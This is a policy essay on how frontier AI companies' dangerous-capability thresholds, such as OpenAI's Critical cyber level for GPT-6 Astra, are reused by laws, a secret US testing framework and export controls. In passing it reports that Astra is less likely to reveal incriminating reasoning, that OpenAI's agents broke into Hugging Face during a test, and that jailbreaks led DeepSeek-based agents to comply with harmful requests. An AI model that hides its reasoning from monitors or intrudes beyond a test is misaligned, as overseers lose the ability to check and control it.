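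### Astra and the Critical threshold

GPT-6 Astra is a good example, because OpenAI declared it Critical and then sold it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on tests run over the previous few days.

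By 1 September OpenAI was sure. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, so OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led work, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer when a hardened browser opened a single file.

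The framework called for a halt in development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for this level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. It held back its largest training run until 28 August but continued smaller experiments under stricter controls. OpenAI can argue that this satisfied the framework, since it had written the new requirements by the time it confirmed the Critical level.

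Astra went on sale on 3 September, with its most advanced hacking abilities at first limited to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. It reports some unflattering findings, including that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes the model harder to monitor. OpenAI (2026) has amended the full card at least twice since.

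A hostile official could also find plenty to quote in the same documents. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk its models into forbidden hacking work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in 12 still got through. An official who wanted Astra withdrawn could cite that figure without mentioning the filters and monitoring outside the model, which are meant to catch some of those requests.

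### Laws that refer to the frameworks

The frameworks began as voluntary promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess their thresholds, and the RAISE Act imposes a similar duty. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice promise to write a framework with defined risk tiers and give it to the European Commission.

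Legislators copied the idea in these laws from the companies and kept its aim, so this isn't reuse. But the laws remove one defence against reuse, because a large developer can no longer avoid it by having no thresholds.

Companies have responded by keeping separate documents for regulators. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic addresses that definition in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework that covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's safety policy can then keep a higher threshold for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

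### The government's secret threshold

The US government now has its own threshold under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how good a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Because the test covers only cyber ability, a model that could help design a new pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

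The rest is formally voluntary. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. Developers and officials then choose those partners together.

Nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress calls the June action against Anthropic, ten days later, a stark contradiction of this promise. But the action is quite consistent with the order's wording, because the disclaimer limits only the section on testing, and the general provisions preserve agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export control. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't sue on the promise.

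The White House says it finished the framework on 1 August, but it hasn't published the text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies have read it, while officials largely left out developers of open-source models. On 1 September, Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, sued four government offices for information on the framework, its legal basis and the participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The first response was 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 10 September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the text was still unpublished, and little had changed a month later. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026)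 lists among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the order's approach to AI with the Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on dual-use goods such as lasers and sensors. The aims are similar, but Wassenaar publishes its lists, so an exporter can look up whether a laser is on them. As *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out, a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by taking part.

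### Copying the threshold, or just the label

The drafters of the chip tariff could copy total processing performance because an importer can work it out from a data sheet. Nobody can work out from a data sheet whether a model provides what OpenAI calls "meaningful counterfactual assistance". If BIS wanted to write a company's biological threshold into an export rule, it would first have to decide whose tests count and which baseline to compare the results with.

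Requiring a licence for any model whose developer has declared a threshold crossed would be simple to write into law but bad policy. The rule would cover Astra but miss an equally capable model whose developer had tested it carelessly or set a slightly higher threshold.

The government's label is much easier to copy. Once the NSA director has designated a model as a covered frontier model, the drafters of any later rule can refer to the designation without explaining its basis. They could require an export licence for covered models, or forbid federal contractors to use unreviewed ones. Congress did much the same in the BIOSECURE Act by using the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies to decide who may supply laboratories. The main obstacles are legal. BIS would need authority from the export control statute, and it is still unsettled whether using a model over the internet counts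 as an export.

### Moving a line that nobody can see

The secrecy matters most when a threshold is redrawn. Suppose two rival models score 70 and 74 on the classified test. A threshold of 72 would send one company into review and let the other launch, and neither company could tell whether the gap reflected a real difference in danger or somebody's preference. By contrast, outsiders could work out from published speeds that the drafters of the chip tariff had aimed it at two products.

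A month's delay is also a significant burden for developers. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June and released Astra 69 days later, so a full 30-day review would have taken up more than two-fifths of the time between them.

Such manipulation is less likely because the NSA director must consult several other officials, and because an intelligence agency has its own reasons to want accurate assessments of what models can do. The order also allows officials to share test results with developers "as appropriate", which might let a company notice suspicious results.

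Even a threshold set in good faith will need to be moved. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026 and reached Critical by September. A fixed threshold will soon cover ordinary commercial products, as supercomputer export limits did in the 1990s, and developers will lobby to raise it. They may well be right, but if outsiders can't see the old threshold or the new one, they won't be able to tell whether the change corrects an outdated threshold or does developers a favour.

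Officials could stretch one threshold in Anthropic's policy without changing its wording. The threshold covers AI that can automate the work of top research teams in fields where rapid progress could disrupt the "global balance of power". Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, though it currently tests only for AI research. Anthropic is partly concerned that automated research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. But an official who wanted to hold back a competitor's robotics industry could cite the same passage as a recognised safety standard.

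### Trading access

The order gives officials something to bargain with, because they can grant or withhold trusted-partner status. A bank or allied government that gets a strong hacking model early can repair its systems before criminals have the same tool. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners, so an official could hint that a country would get a place more easily if it lowered a tariff, or that a developer's review would go faster if it built a data centre in the right state.

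A government would find it harder to get money from an AI developer than a concession in kind. The import duty that stood in for an export fee on Nvidia's H200 wouldn't work for a model that customers use over the internet, because the model never passes through customs. Concessions in kind, such as Anthropic's promise in June of computing time for government research, would avoid this problem. That promise had some connection to the risk, but future ones wouldn't have to.

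Competition limits the leverage, because an ally that can download a nearly equivalent Chinese model won't give up much for early access to an American one. But the very best models, which are the ones the threshold covers, have no such substitute.

### Another letter

Discretionary licensing has already happened once and could easily happen again. BIS can require a license by sending a letter that states a risk, and it can now take that risk from a system card. In a letter about Astra, BIS could have quoted OpenAI's statement that the model was its first at the Critical level.

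No such letter stopped Astra. So far, a company's own declarations are a poor guide to what the government will do. In June it shut down a model whose developer seems to have had no cyber threshold, and in September it let through one whose developer had announced that the model met its highest cyber threshold. The reasons could be innocent, since OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its safeguards and had promised to work with government agencies on testing the model. But a rival developer might reasonably conclude that good relations with officials count for more than anything in a safety framework. A commentator in War on the Rocks argued that, even if the government's technical case was sound, the failure in June was the lack of a trusted, standard process for testing the claim and choosing a proportionate remedy.

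### What officials did with tests of DeepSeek

The government has also used safety tests against foreign models. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI, the government's testing office, to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. That autumn CAISI published an evaluation comparing several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on 19 benchmarks.

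Some of the results were about safety. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American models. When testers used a common technique for bypassing refusals, that model complied with 94% of openly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Others were about price and performance. CAISI found that one American model performed similarly to DeepSeek's best for about a third less money.

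Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used all of these findings together. He announced that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". His department also promotes American exports, and President Trump had ordered a programme to sell American AI abroad that July. The security test therefore also served as sales material, but it is not a clean example of reuse because the strategic aim was there from the start. The security findings are also useful in their own right, since a company choosing a model to handle its customer records should want to know how easily a stranger can hijack it.

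CAISI found the Chinese models weaker than the American ones, especially at software and cyber tasks, and did not find that DeepSeek had crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. Officials warned buyers off a Chinese model that was less capable and poorly safeguarded, and less than nine months later forced an American model offline partly because it was so capable. Both judgements could be right, since weak safeguards and strong capabilities are different dangers. But if "unsafe" can mean either, officials will usually be able to find a test that supports restricting a given model.

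Outsiders could at least check the DeepSeek report and dispute its choice of comparisons. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported that officials told CAISI in June to stop releasing its assessments while they carried out the new executive order. If that policy still holds, an American official could tell an ally that tests had found a Chinese model dangerous, and the ally would have to take the claim on trust.

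### Why a developer might say less

A careful company could declare early that a model had crossed a threshold when this only meant adding safeguards, but if the declaration might also mean suddenly losing its customers, the company has a reason to test less, set its thresholds higher or publish less.

A company could get a reassuring result without lying, because tests of dangerous abilities depend on how hard the tester tries to elicit them. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it judged the risk to be low (Anthropic, 2026). Such admissions are useful to other researchers, but lawyers would be quick to cut them if officials might quote them.

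The phrase "cannot rule out" is especially exposed to reuse. OpenAI used it about Astra after a few days of tests. Anthropic was in a similar position in February 2026, when it became increasingly hard for the company to be confident that its models had not crossed a research threshold. It published a report on the risk of sabotage instead of relying on its own judgement. Early warnings like these are valuable because they come before the evidence is complete, but that is also when companies can most easily withhold them.

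The clearest evidence since June points the other way. OpenAI could have learned from Anthropic's experience, and from the government's request to hold back GPT-5.6, but it still went public about Astra nearly four weeks before release. The Astra case deserves limited weight, though, because OpenAI had just had a serious security incident and badly needed to look candid. Tests that companies decide not to run also leave no trace, like the applications that software firms in the 1990s never made for encryption licences they expected to be refused.

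Changes to thresholds are easier to spot than changes to tests. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, now that its models are approaching or reaching the Critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It has good reasons to, since the old text was mostly about release and the recent trouble came from models in testing. If the new version raises the bar for Critical without new evidence about the danger, that would be the first solid sign of the problem. Anthropic also revised its threshold for new weapons, but on 26 May, before the June order.

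Some pressures discourage developers from staying silent. SB 53 penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers also like to advertise how capable their models are, and warning that a model can break into hardened systems helps them do that. The secret federal framework may instead encourage silence, because a company can satisfy officials by reporting to them in confidence while telling the public less.

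### When reuse would be right

Some apparent reuse would be sound safety policy. Suppose a company concludes that its model could help a well-funded team build a new pathogen, and BIS uses that finding to refuse a license to export the weights. The company wrote the threshold to decide on its own safeguards, but the export decision would address the same danger. Just Security notes that someone who holds the weights can run the model without restrictions and modify it for malicious purposes.

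The companies already treat stolen weights as one of the main routes to disaster. For models that could help make new weapons, Anthropic recommends security at roughly the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. It is hard to see why a company should be free to sell a model to a foreign intelligence service that must not be able to steal it. Too much restriction is also easier to correct than too little, because nobody can recall weights that have spread. Anthropic argues that outside bodies should eventually judge developers' safety cases, since no company can commit to the strictest measures while its rivals ignore them.

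This argument applies to model weights, and perhaps to a few customers whom nobody can monitor. It doesn't apply to ordinary use of a hosted model with working filters, though Just Security has published a warning that an adversary could extract missile-guidance code through a public interface. The argument is also weaker when the same ability is available elsewhere. Google's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another public model is as capable and less protected, because its own release would then add little risk. By the same logic, once a Chinese laboratory has posted an equally dangerous model online, keeping the American one out of Brazil adds little protection.

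### Remedies

Publishing the criteria would do the most good. Developers could train models to pass a public test, and attackers could learn from it what to look for. Those are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but not the standard. OpenAI's definition of Critical, for example, is two sentences long and doesn't help attackers. In the Iraq sanctions, the Security Council ended most of the arbitrary holds on civilian goods by adopting a detailed list.

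Stating the purpose of a safety designation is a weak safeguard against reuse on its own, because the export control statute already has so many purposes that nearly any use fits one of them. It would work better for Congress to forbid using the designation for tariffs, fees or procurement.

Expiry dates suit AI restrictions particularly well because a model may be out of date within months. The June order had no end date, and Anthropic had no standard to meet. A restriction that lapsed after, say, 30 days unless officials made a fresh finding would have given both sides something to work towards. But governments can also use expiry dates to bargain. China's suspensions of its mineral controls run out at about the same time as its tariff truce with the United States, which maintains the threat that the controls will return. To prevent this use, renewal of an AI restriction would have to depend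 on evidence about the model.

The difficulty with court review is timing. If officials had to persuade a judge before restricting any model, they might never have obtained the June order. But a developer can post weights online in an afternoon, and a judge's decision a week later would come too late to prevent the release. The Center for American Progress proposes letting a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to override the restriction. It describes the recently introduced Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at some of this. For releases that can't be undone, it seems better to restrict first and review within days.

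Separate thresholds for safeguards and for denial would fix the central confusion in the June dispute, when Anthropic argued about how well its filters worked and an official responded by pointing to Mythos's capabilities. A safeguard threshold can be low and cautious, because crossing it only means more work. A denial threshold should depend on the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, so a company could avoid denial by improving them. Separating the two would also protect honest disclosure, since a developer could declare a model Critical without conceding that nobody should have it.

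A fair procedure in Washington doesn't help a hospital in Lyon that loses its model overnight, so allies need a different kind of protection. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* stresses that the June order gives the US government an exclusive first look at covered models, and that a classified threshold determines which models are covered. An agreement could promise allied testing institutes the same preview, and promise hospitals and network defenders some weeks' notice before they lose access to a model. Governments would have to settle this before the next dispute, since an ally that asks for guarantees during one is likely to have to give something in return.
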